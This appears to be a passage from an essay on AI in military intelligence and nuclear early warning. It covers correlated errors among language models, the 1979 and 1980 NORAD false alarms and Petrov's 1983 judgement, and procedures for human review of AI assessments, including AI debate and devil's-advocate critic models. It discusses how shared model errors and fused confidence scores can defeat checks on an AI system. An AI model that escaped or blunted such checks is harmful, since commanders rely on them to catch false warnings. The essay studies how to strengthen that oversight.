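After a mistake like the one at Minab, a natural safeguard is to ask a second agency for its own assessment. Agreement between the two agencies is weaker evidence that they are right if they used the same language model, or two models that make the same mistakes. Unlike in circular reporting, the reports behind the two assessments can be entirely separate, so an officer could trace every source and find no overlap.

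Suppose two agencies each use a system that draws a false connection in 10% of cases. If the errors are independent, both systems will be wrong together in 1% of cases, and their false connections will seldom match. But if the agencies share a model, and a flaw in that model causes false connections in 8% of cases, both systems will be wrong together in at least 8% of cases, with much the same false connections.

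Different models share errors too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice problems and found 160 that every model answered incorrectly. Each problem had nine wrong answers, so if the models had chosen among these at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On one problem all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. The answer key may be wrong on some of these problems, so the most extreme cases may be weaker evidence of shared error than they appear.

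*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three datasets, including one on judging résumés. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of theirs, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors. An agency that replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones should get fewer errors, but the second model may be less useful for catching the errors that remain.

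Models can also agree on a wrong answer because the question is misleading, just as two good analysts can fall for the same deception. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish this from a special similarity between two models. The researchers run each model five times on a question and compare every run of one with every run of the other, which gives 25 pairings. Suppose one model gives a certain wrong answer in four runs, the other gives it in three, and all the remaining runs are correct. Both models give the same wrong answer in 12 pairings, and both are correct in 2. The method excludes those 2, so the score is 12 out of 23, or 52%. The researchers then pool the score over many questions and compare it with the score they would expect from the two models' error rates and from how often other models'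 wrong answers coincide on the same questions. Only agreement above that expected score suggests that these two models are especially similar.

None of these tests used intelligence reports, and results for written assessments could be better or worse. Free prose can be wrong in many more ways than a choice from ten answers, so two systems may be less likely to make the same error. But only a few conclusions matter to a commander, perhaps "attack", "exercise" or "bluff", and two systems could easily reach the same one for different bad reasons.

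Shared error is also much older than language models. The Senate committee blamed part of the Iraq failure on a "collective presumption", and several allied governments also believed Iraq had the weapons. But more people can now depend on a single system. Much of the American military uses Maven, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. When an ally's headquarters confirms an American assessment, it now makes sense to ask whether both relied on the same software.

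### Objecting to a finished text

An analyst who notices a problem still has to persuade other people. On 4 February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council, the one American intelligence official who had met Curveball read a draft of the speech and sent his doubts to a CIA manager. The manager replied that the war would happen regardless and that the people in charge "probably aren't terribly interested in whether Curve Ball knows what he's talking about", though he did suggest sending someone a sentence or two of warning. Powell's speech still described the mobile laboratories that Curveball had reported.

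The official had a serious objection, but he raised it the day before the speech, when the text was nearly finished and an audience was waiting. Acting on it then would have meant removing one of the speech's most vivid claims. If he had raised it while analysts were still deciding what to make of Curveball, they could have addressed it by changing a sentence.

A language model can put every objector in something like this position, because its first draft already looks finished. When people write a joint assessment, they argue over sentences as they go, and a doubt can change the wording before anyone is attached to it. A model's draft may reach them complete. Suppose a model takes seconds to write a draft containing twelve claims, and an analyst needs ten minutes to trace each claim to its source. Checking them all would take her two hours. If the commander will decide in half an hour,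 she can check only three and has to guess which three to choose.

Colleagues may ask a dissenting analyst what is really going on. If she thinks the fuel trucks, the cancelled leave and the idle ferries are unrelated, she can only honestly answer that no single story connects them. That answer can be correct and still sound evasive beside a fluent paragraph that explains everything. In the Lowy Institute's fictional crisis, staff cut caveats to meet a demand for speed, and "dissent starts to sound like delay". The staff have an audit trail, but nobody can read it fast enough to use it.

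People also find it hard to disagree alone. In experiments in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the actors about 37% of the time, though the right answer was plain. When one other person gave the correct answer, they erred only about a quarter as often. Asch's students had no stake in the answer and faced strangers, so the figures do not apply directly to a command post. But they suggest that merging views can do harm that is easy to miss, by leaving dissenters unaware of each other. If a blended judgment had hidden the Energy Department's doubts about the tubes, a sceptic elsewhere would have thought he was the only one.

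The possible consequences for the objector are also lopsided, because everyone will know if she delays the response to a real attack, but if she fails to stop a strike based on a false warning, the mistake may never come out. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, point out that a pre-emptive strike based on an AI system's reading of troop movements is nearly impossible to prove wrong afterwards, because nobody can know what the other side would have done. This applies mainly to judgments about intentions. Inspectors could search Iraq for weapons, and soldiers could search the house in Abbottabad, but no search can establish whether a destroyed army would have crossed the border.

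### Using AI to produce alternatives

A language model can also make it easier to object. The analyst with half an hour could ask it which report supports each of the twelve claims, and start with any that have no support it can find. She could also ask for the best innocent explanation of the same reports, and it would be written as fluently as the original. A junior officer may find it easier to forward a machine's list of weak assumptions than to tell a general that he is wrong. AI sometimes helped in this way in the nuclear crisis workshop that Pogrebna and Paul describe.

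Minab is the strongest case for this use. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. A program that looked for evidence against each target could have found the school's website, and fatigue would not have affected it over thousands of records. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told the newspaper that these functions have already caught some anomalies. This claim would be stronger evidence if it included the number of anomalies and false alarms.

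The benefit in the Iraq case would have been smaller. Analysts had already thought of the rockets and written that explanation down, so software that suggested it would have added nothing. Software might have helped more by attaching a probability to each layer of the argument about the trucks and keeping the State Department's remark about African uranium next to the passage it disputed.

Machine-generated alternatives also have weaknesses. A model that reuses the original search results will have the same gaps, and a second model may share the first one's errors. If every assessment comes with five alternatives, readers will probably learn to skip them, just as commanders set aside the alerts on old targets.

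A machine-generated alternative also has no analyst who believes it and can argue for it. When a reader dismissed the Energy Department's view of the tubes, centrifuge engineers could come to the next meeting and argue. The third item on a generated list usually gets no further consideration once a commander dismisses it, unless an officer in the room agrees with it and is willing to defend it. Human devil's advocates, whose job is to argue against the main view, have a milder form of the same problem, since everyone knows they may not believe what they are saying.

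## False missile warnings and the use of independent sensors

An officer who doubts a missile alarm can sometimes check it against an independent sensor, whereas an analyst who doubts a written assessment has to persuade other people. American officers checked other sensors in 1979 and 1980, when their screens falsely showed Soviet attacks. In 1983, a Soviet officer had to judge a similar alarm before a second sensor could have detected any missiles.

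### Two kinds of sensor

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two American senators who investigated the false alarms, describes how the system would confirm an attack. Satellites detect the heat of a burning missile motor shortly after launch, and radars on the ground later track the missile. The senators call this "dual phenomenology", meaning that the two types of sensor respond to different physical effects.

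The same thing will seldom fool two sensors that detect different physical effects. In 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The moon reflects radio waves but does not produce the heat of a missile launch. Sunlight on clouds can look like a launch to a heat sensor, but a radar would find no missile to track. A second satellite of the same design is a much weaker check because the same sunlight could fool both.

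Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. Each type of sensor is certain to detect an attack, but also gives a false alarm one day in 1,000.

| What the sensors report | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| One type reports an attack | 0.1% |
| Both types report an attack, and their errors are independent | 50% |
| Both types report an attack, but a shared fault produces false alarms in both one day in 10,000 | 1% |

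The shared fault in the last row is one-tenth as likely as a false alarm from either sensor alone, but it removes nearly all the benefit of adding a second sensor.

Requiring both types of sensor to confirm an attack also raises the chance of missing a real one. If each type independently detects 95% of attacks, both will detect only about 90%. An attacker could prevent confirmation by destroying the radars first. Commanders therefore take some precautions, such as starting the engines of their bombers, on much weaker evidence than they would want before retaliating.

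### The exercise data of 9 November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, watches for attacks. In November 1979, it planned to test new software by simulating a world war on an off-line backup system, according to the US Space Force. The simulated attack appeared on the live warning screens instead.

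Press reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion because nobody could explain how the test data had reached the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. The same attack appeared at NORAD, at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's main and alternate command posts. As the Union of Concerned Scientists notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, it therefore did not look like a local fault. But all four displays showed data from NORAD's computer, so their agreement was circular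 reporting.

The satellites and some of the radars also had direct lines to SAC and the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at both places noticed that the sensors were working normally and showed no attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them showed none. A conference of officers judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD took eight minutes to reach its own assessment.

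American radars of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines near the coast. On either account, the formal answer might have come after the first missiles landed, so checking the raw readings in the first minute mattered more. NORAD had already sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that bomber crews also went to their planes, but Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had raised their alert level.

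The best-known part of the story is also the least certain. In a 1996 memoir, former CIA director Robert Gates repeated what Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had told him. Brzezinski said that a military assistant woke him at three in the morning and reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned that other sensors showed nothing. The hour and the rising count resemble the alarm of June 1980, so Gates or Brzezinski may have combined two events.

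### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

The table follows the account that Brown sent to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

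| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and soon 220 that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 | Senior officers end their conference |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

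SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, whose screens were clear because they received their data by another route. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. In 1979 every screen had shown the same thing, so officers did not have that last clue.

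The radars that watched for missiles from the Soviet Union sent their data only to NORAD. SAC's staff could not directly check whether the radars had detected the reported 2,020 missiles, so they had to rely on the satellites and the telephone. The conference ended about two minutes after a missile launched at the start of the alarm would have landed.

Engineers added software to catch the error, but it missed the false numbers when they returned on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to its backup computer, stopped using attack warnings as test messages, and installed a screen that showed its staff what they were sending to everyone else. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors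 at the GAO, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test site to prevent another accident like the one in 1979. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money.

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the country had not been close to starting a nuclear war, but the GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarized by the National Security Archive, thought that officials were too easily reassured, because the same fault could have been far more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. His concern was realistic, because in March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines for training, and one briefly seemed as if it might be heading for North America. If the chip had failed that day, the direct sensor readings would have shown real launches.

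Brown had the opposite worry as well. He told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead officers to ignore a real one.

### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

The evidence for the Soviet case is much thinner. Most of the detail comes from interviews that the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, gave many years later, and there is no published Soviet inquiry to compare with the American ones.

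The warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. According to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), Petrov doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five, and he knew the system was new and fairly untested. He decided the alarm was probably false and did not report an attack. The satellites had misidentified sunlight and clouds as missiles. His superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol.

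In his interviews Petrov also said that the computer had given the alarm its highest reliability rating and that radar operators had seen nothing. At first, the lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence that the alarm was false. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes, and ground radars can detect it only from around halfway through, once it has risen above their horizon. Before then, the radar screens would have been empty whether or not an attack was coming.

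Petrov therefore had to rely mainly on whether the attack made sense. Suppose half of all false alarms show only a few missiles, but 1 real attack in 100 starts that way. Seeing five missiles then has a likelihood ratio of 1/50, which cuts the odds of a real attack by a factor of 50. But this reasoning depends on a guess about American plans. A small strike meant to kill the leaders in Moscow might also have begun with five missiles.

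Messmer's claim that Petrov saved the world from nuclear escalation may be too strong, since Petrov's superiors would also have had to believe the alarm and choose to retaliate. Miles found that the General Staff readily accepted Petrov's judgement, but he had made that easy by calling the alarm false. Nobody can know how they would have responded in that tense autumn if he had reported the alarm as real.

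### How AI fusion could remove the independence

The sensors worked properly during the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. The errors arose in the computers and communications systems that handled their data. Officers could recognize the errors because the raw readings reached them by a separate route. Two sensors are therefore independent only if all the systems that process their data and carry it to the officer's screen are also independent.

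A single AI model that interprets both the satellite and radar data would create a new shared source of error, even if the sensors were completely independent. The model might infer from the satellite data that an attack is likely and then interpret an ambiguous radar echo as confirmation. The radar would appear to confirm the satellite warning independently, even though the satellite data had influenced how the model interpreted the echo.

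Training data could cause another shared fault. Messmer notes that there are few data from nuclear crises and none from a large nuclear attack. Engineers would therefore have to train the model partly on simulations. The false attack of 1979 was itself a simulation, so a model trained on similar ones might have been especially likely to classify it as real.

A combined confidence score can hide disagreement between sensors. If the satellites indicate an attack with 99% confidence and the radars with 1%, a simple average is 50%. The average is also 50% if both sensors give 50%. When the sensors disagree, an officer should ask whether one has failed or whether the missiles are still below the radar's horizon. When both are unsure, she should wait for a clearer signal. She cannot tell these cases apart if the screen shows only the combined score.

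A sensor can also give a false warning with high confidence. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) reports that on 3 October 1979 one of three radars on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile towards the sea off Oregon. Hart and Goldwater identify the object as an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. The radar had probably measured the object's path well enough, but that did not establish that it was a missile. An AI's confidence may be even harder to interpret. Pogrebna and Paul describe a nuclear crisis workshop in which some participants complained that they did not know what their simulated AI was optimizing.

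Software can also protect the independence of the two sensor feeds. Engineers could use a separate model for each feed, train the models on different data and run them on different computers. A third program could then compare the results and report any disagreement instead of averaging them. In 1979, such a program could have shown at once that 200 missiles on the display had no match on the radars.

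Automation would also help with the volume of harmless signals, since people who dismiss many of them every day may well dismiss a real warning eventually. Sensors sensitive enough to catch every launch also react to many other things. In the first half of 1980, American officers held 2,159 routine conferences about unthreatening events, about 12 a day, and another 69 about possible threats.

### The time budget

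Suppose the Soviet Union launches intercontinental missiles at the United States. Satellites give 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars about 15. If officers wait for the radars, then take 6 minutes to assess the attack, and if an order to retaliate needs 4 minutes to take effect, the president has 5 minutes to decide:

15 − 6 − 4 = 5

The president's 5 minutes to decide fall within the three to seven minutes that Gates gives. If software cut the assessment to one minute, the president would have 10 minutes instead. This is why some claim that faster fusion gives leaders more time to think. Messmer, for example, argues that AI in early warning could leave more time to decide and to calm a crisis.

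The arithmetic is right, but the extra minutes help only if people use them to think. In 1979 officers used the six minutes of assessment to compare the display with the sensors. If software produced its conclusion in ten seconds, they could spend the remaining time checking it. They could also pass it straight on, and the president would then receive an unexamined warning sooner. Dennis Phua warned in a June 2026 RSIS commentary that faster systems may leave states less time to test an interpretation before acting on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants in a February 2025 workshop feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and so speed up the whole conflict.

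Faster software also cannot make a missile rise above the radar's horizon sooner. With the figures above, waiting for the radars takes about half of the missile's flight time. A system that reported 97% confidence from the satellites alone, two minutes after launch, would strongly tempt leaders not to wait. They would have more time to decide than before but, like Petrov, data from only one type of sensor.

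Missiles from submarines are the hardest case because saving even one minute would matter, but people also have the least time to question the machine's warning. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) reports that after the alarm about Oregon, William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, said it had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

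Neither side of this argument has much direct evidence. Records from 1980 show that officers recognized the error within minutes but took half an hour to end the alert, which suggests that computing was not the main cause of delay. The Federation of American Scientists adds that governments can gain decision time without AI and should compare the risks of each method. For example, a country whose forces can survive a first strike does not have to decide before the missiles land.

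Phua suggests asking whether a response to a warning is visible to others, can be reversed, creates commitments, and narrows later choices. By these tests, starting the bombers' engines in June 1980 was a fairly safe precaution, because the crews could shut them down again. Launching the Pacific Command's airborne command post was riskier. It took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours. If Soviet officers had been tracking it, they could have interpreted it as a sign of American preparations.

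### AI in early warning in 2025 and 2026

Armed forces say little about AI in their nuclear warning systems, and most of what is public concerns the United States. The Federation of American Scientists reported in June 2025 that parts of the American system already used AI, mainly for early warning and signal processing. This is "classic" AI, which follows rules written by programmers. One of its tasks is to fuse data from several command centres. The United States was probably exploring machine learning as well, but it was unclear whether this extended to considering generative AI, which includes language models. Much of the system was too old to run modern AI.

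These findings summarize a one-day unclassified meeting of 30 people, so they are informed opinion, not an inventory. The participants also counted early warning among the lower-risk uses, at least with rule-based software. That is reasonable if it means only that such software is predictable, always giving the same output for the same input. But the computers of 1979 and 1980 contained no machine learning, and their false warnings still sent crews running to their bombers.

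Governments have made promises mainly about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision. Four of the five major nuclear powers had made similar political statements by early 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but they had not agreed on what human control means in practice. The workshop's participants knew of no American guidance for judging where AI should be allowed in the nuclear command system.

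The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went somewhat further, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. "Informing" presumably includes missile warning. But an officer who monitors a fused score and forwards it would count as a human in the loop, even if she couldn't see the satellite and radar readings separately.

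A president could therefore make the decision alone, as the pledges require, but base it on a warning that one model had produced from every sensor. A pledge that covered warning would have to address how the data reach the president. It could require, for instance, that satellite and radar readings go to the command posts by separate routes and that no single model interprets both. States would struggle to verify each other's compliance with such a rule, but each could adopt it for its own protection.

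## Procedures for human review

In November 1979, officers recognized a false attack warning within a minute because raw sensor readings reached them by a separate line. A written assessment of an adversary's plans seldom comes with an independent check, so a reviewer has to create one by going back to the original reports or by forming a view before reading the AI's output. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, but mostly on students, doctors and online volunteers, and only a few times on intelligence analysts.

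### Tracing claims and counting sources

The most direct check is to follow a claim back to where it began:

1. Split the text into single claims, and treat each connecting phrase ("as part of", "in preparation for") as a claim of its own.
2. Mark the claims that the recommended action depends on.
3. Open the original report behind each marked claim, not a summary of it.
4. Find out where that report's author got the information, and count separate origins instead of reports.
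5. Rewrite each claim at the strength its origin allows, or delete it.

Splitting out the connecting phrases exposes false integration, and counting origins exposes circular reporting.

For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the answers of four AI search engines against the pages they cited. The citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. Those products are old, and current ones probably do better. But the answers that readers found more useful also tended to have less accurate citations, so a reader's impression of quality was a poor guide to what needed checking.

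Even a low error rate adds up over a whole assessment. If each of the twelve claims in an assessment has a 98% chance of being sound, about one such assessment in five contains at least one unsound claim.

Tracing a claim to its sources cannot reveal a report that the search program never retrieved, and reviewers can trace a claim only as far as their access allows. In 2002, anyone tracing the claim about Iraq's mobile laboratories would have had to stop at a German report. An agency that will not name its source could still answer a narrower question, such as whether another agency is quoting the same man.

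### Recording a judgment first

A reviewer can also form her own judgment before she sees the AI's assessment. She reads the main reports without the AI's text, writes down a probability and her reason for it, and saves both so that she cannot edit them. The software then shows its assessment. If she changes her probability, she notes which report changed her mind. This targets automation bias, because she can no longer shift toward the AI's assessment without noticing.

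A second reviewer who knows the first reviewer's conclusion can repeat the same mistake, as happened at the FBI in 2004. After the Madrid train bombings, an FBI examiner wrongly matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed with the match. The Spanish police, who had doubted it, traced the print to an Algerian man. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the colleague who verified the match had known the first examiner's conclusion.

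In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays of animals with help from an AI. Some saw the AI's findings at once, while others had to enter provisional findings first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. On this evidence, recording a judgment first makes people hold on to their own view but does not make them better at telling good advice from bad, so it helps most where the reviewer knows the subject well.

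Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer does not fully prevent automation bias. Participants in the aircraft surveys answered first, and some still switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong.

Reading everything first would also defeat the purpose of automated fusion. A quicker alternative is for the reviewer to take a minute to write down how likely an attack seemed before the day's reports arrived, which gives her a starting figure for Bayes' rule. If the assessment then puts the chance of an attack at 90% based on three reports, she can work out how strong those reports would have to be to justify that figure.

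### Steps that make the reader stop

Software can impose a pause without asking for a full written judgment. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people chose changes to meals that would cut carbohydrates. One design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and another showed it only if they clicked to ask. People using these designs still followed some wrong suggestions, but less often than when the screen gave them a suggestion and an explanation immediately. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An office that chooses its software by user satisfaction could therefore easily reject the designs that work best against overreliance.

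In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive subjects were logically sound. People who received a question from the AI caught more flawed statements than people who received an explanation, although the explanations were always correct. A fusion system might similarly show the question "Which report places this officer in the 4th Brigade?" instead of a statement that he belongs to it.

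In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Siddharth Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues gave people logic puzzles with and without time pressure. Time pressure changed which kinds of AI help were most useful, and people who relied heavily on the AI used the same help differently from those who did not. A form of AI help that works in a quiet office may therefore fail on a night watch, so the military would have to test it there.

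Pausing for 30 seconds on each assessment to answer a review question adds 25 minutes to the shift of an officer who handles 50 of them. Habit is a bigger problem, because an officer who sees the same question 50 times a night will soon answer it without reading it. It makes more sense to reserve such questions for assessments that would trigger force movements.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

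Richards Heuer of the CIA designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. An analyst who uses it takes these steps:

1. List every plausible explanation, including the harmless ones.
2. List the evidence, including expected signs that are missing.
3. Draw a table and mark whether each item fits each explanation.
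4. Drop the items that fit all the explanations equally well.
5. Rank the explanations by how much evidence contradicts them, and prefer the one with the least.
6. Check which few items the result depends on, and list future events that would change it.

Analysis of competing hypotheses is well suited to catching false integration, at least in principle. An analyst who has to write "three unrelated events" as a hypothesis at the top of a column must ask which evidence contradicts it.

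The experiments on ACH are less encouraging. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Paul Lehner and colleagues asked people to investigate an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. ACH reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or to work as they liked. Those trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the undue influence of the order in which evidence arrives.

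Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami had published a related analysis in 2018, apparently of the same 50 analysts, so the two papers are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. The ACH group judged the usefulness of information better, but the other group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. The researchers improved accuracy far more by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts, which software can do instantly. These two steps cut the average error by 61%.

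One weakness of ACH is that people who fill in a table tend to count contradictions, although Heuer told analysts to consider how much each item matters. Suppose three items count against an exercise, but each is only 1.5 times as likely before an attack as during an exercise. A fourth item counts against an attack and is 20 times as likely during an exercise as before an attack. The tally of contradictions is three to one against the exercise, but multiplying the likelihood ratios gives 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 20, or about 0.17, which favours the exercise by almost 6 to 1.

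An office could keep the list of rival explanations, which takes little effort, and replace the tally with likelihood ratios. The experiments tested the whole method, so they do not show whether the list helps by itself.

### A separate team working from raw reports

A second team can catch errors that every reader of the first assessment would share, such as those caused by a missing exercise calendar. For this to work, someone outside the first team has to write the question in neutral terms. The second team then runs its own searches of the archive and writes its answer before seeing the first one and comparing the two. If the teams disagree, the commander receives both answers and the evidence behind the disagreement.

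The choice of reviewers matters as much as their access to raw reports, because reviewers who are independent of the original analysts still bring their own assumptions. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess Soviet strategic forces from the same secret intelligence its own analysts used. Officials had chosen the panel's members for their darker view of Soviet intentions. Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway.

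Team B challenged some complacent estimates, and many of its defenders think that was worth the errors. But the exercise took months. A warning office might have only a few hours and two people who were off shift when the first assessment came out, so it could not repeat the exercise often.

### Israel's review unit

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in October 1973, although Israeli intelligence had many signs of their preparations. Senior analysts believed Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft and missiles, and they dismissed the signs as an exercise. Israeli military intelligence afterwards set up a small review unit to argue against the assessments of its other analysts. Israelis often call the unit *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

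Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the military's intelligence research division, described the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers criticized the division's papers and wrote their own arguing the opposite view. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that nobody else expected. Their memos went straight to the director of military intelligence and the main decision makers. In principle, this solves most of the problems a lone objector faces, since the dissenters had rank, access to secrets, a direct line to senior leaders and no need to apologize for disagreeing.

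On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the review unit had warned several times in the preceding weeks against the prevailing view that Hamas was deterred. These reports rest largely on leaks, and the warnings they describe were of a possible confrontation and did not predict the attack's date or scale. In its own inquiries, published in 2025, the army blamed a long-standing belief that Hamas did not want a full-scale war.

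The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officers had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack more than a year earlier. In July 2023 a signals intelligence analyst gave a more specific warning, writing that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. She was outside the review unit and believed what she wrote, so sincere dissent failed as well.

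If a unit writes a contrary paper whatever the evidence, the arrival of one is not evidence against the prevailing view (its likelihood ratio is 1), and a busy general has some reason to skim it. Only the paper's contents can give him grounds to change his mind. The unit could state in each paper how far its own officers believe the argument, and the general could be required to answer in writing, naming the evidence that leads him to reject it. Neither step would have guaranteed a different decision in 2023, but a written answer would have recorded what that decision depended on.

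### A second model told to argue the opposite

A language model needs only seconds to write a paper arguing against an assessment. An analyst gives a second model the first model's assessment and the archive. She asks it for the strongest innocent explanation, the reports the first model left out, and the exact passage behind each point, then reads those passages herself.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested something similar in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a story. The judges could not read the story, but they could see which of the debaters' quotations from it were genuine. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no debate to read. The test was easier than warning work in one respect, because one of the two answers was always correct,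 whereas an attack and an exercise can both be the wrong explanation.

Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a model play devil's advocate in group decisions. They found some evidence that groups relied on an AI's recommendation more appropriately when the devil's advocate argued against it. Participants did not feel that this made the task much more work.

The benefit shrinks when the critic has the same blind spots as the model it reviews. Suppose 100 assessments each contain a false connection, and a critic with independent errors catches 70 of them, leaving 30. If 80 of the false connections come from a flaw that both models share, the critic can catch only 14 of the other 20, and 86 get through. A model from another company that searches the archive separately should do better, although models from different companies also share many errors.

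A critic told always to object will object even to sound assessments, so the useful part of its answer is a source that a person can open and check, such as a calendar that lists a military exercise.

### What American rules require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, issues directives with rules on uncertainty, alternatives and sources. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers the reasoning in a finished assessment. Analysts must separate what a source reported from what they assume or conclude, and should explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong. They should assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event would have grave consequences, and acknowledge significant contrary information. They should also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

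For probabilities, analysts have to choose from fixed terms. One of the two permitted sets is:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. "High confidence" describes how good the evidence is, but a reader who sees it next to "likely" may think it describes how probable the event is. Many fusion programs display a "confidence score" without making clear whether it measures the quality of the evidence or the probability of the event.

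Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, also dates from January 2015 and requires analysts to add a citation whenever a judgment depends on a source. They should cite the most original source suitable for the purpose. If a source is relevant only in combination with another, the text has to explain why. That rule would have forced someone to justify linking the officer on the telephone to the 4th Brigade. ODNI also encourages analysts to summarize the whole set of sources, including which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. An analyst who does so has to look for circular reporting.

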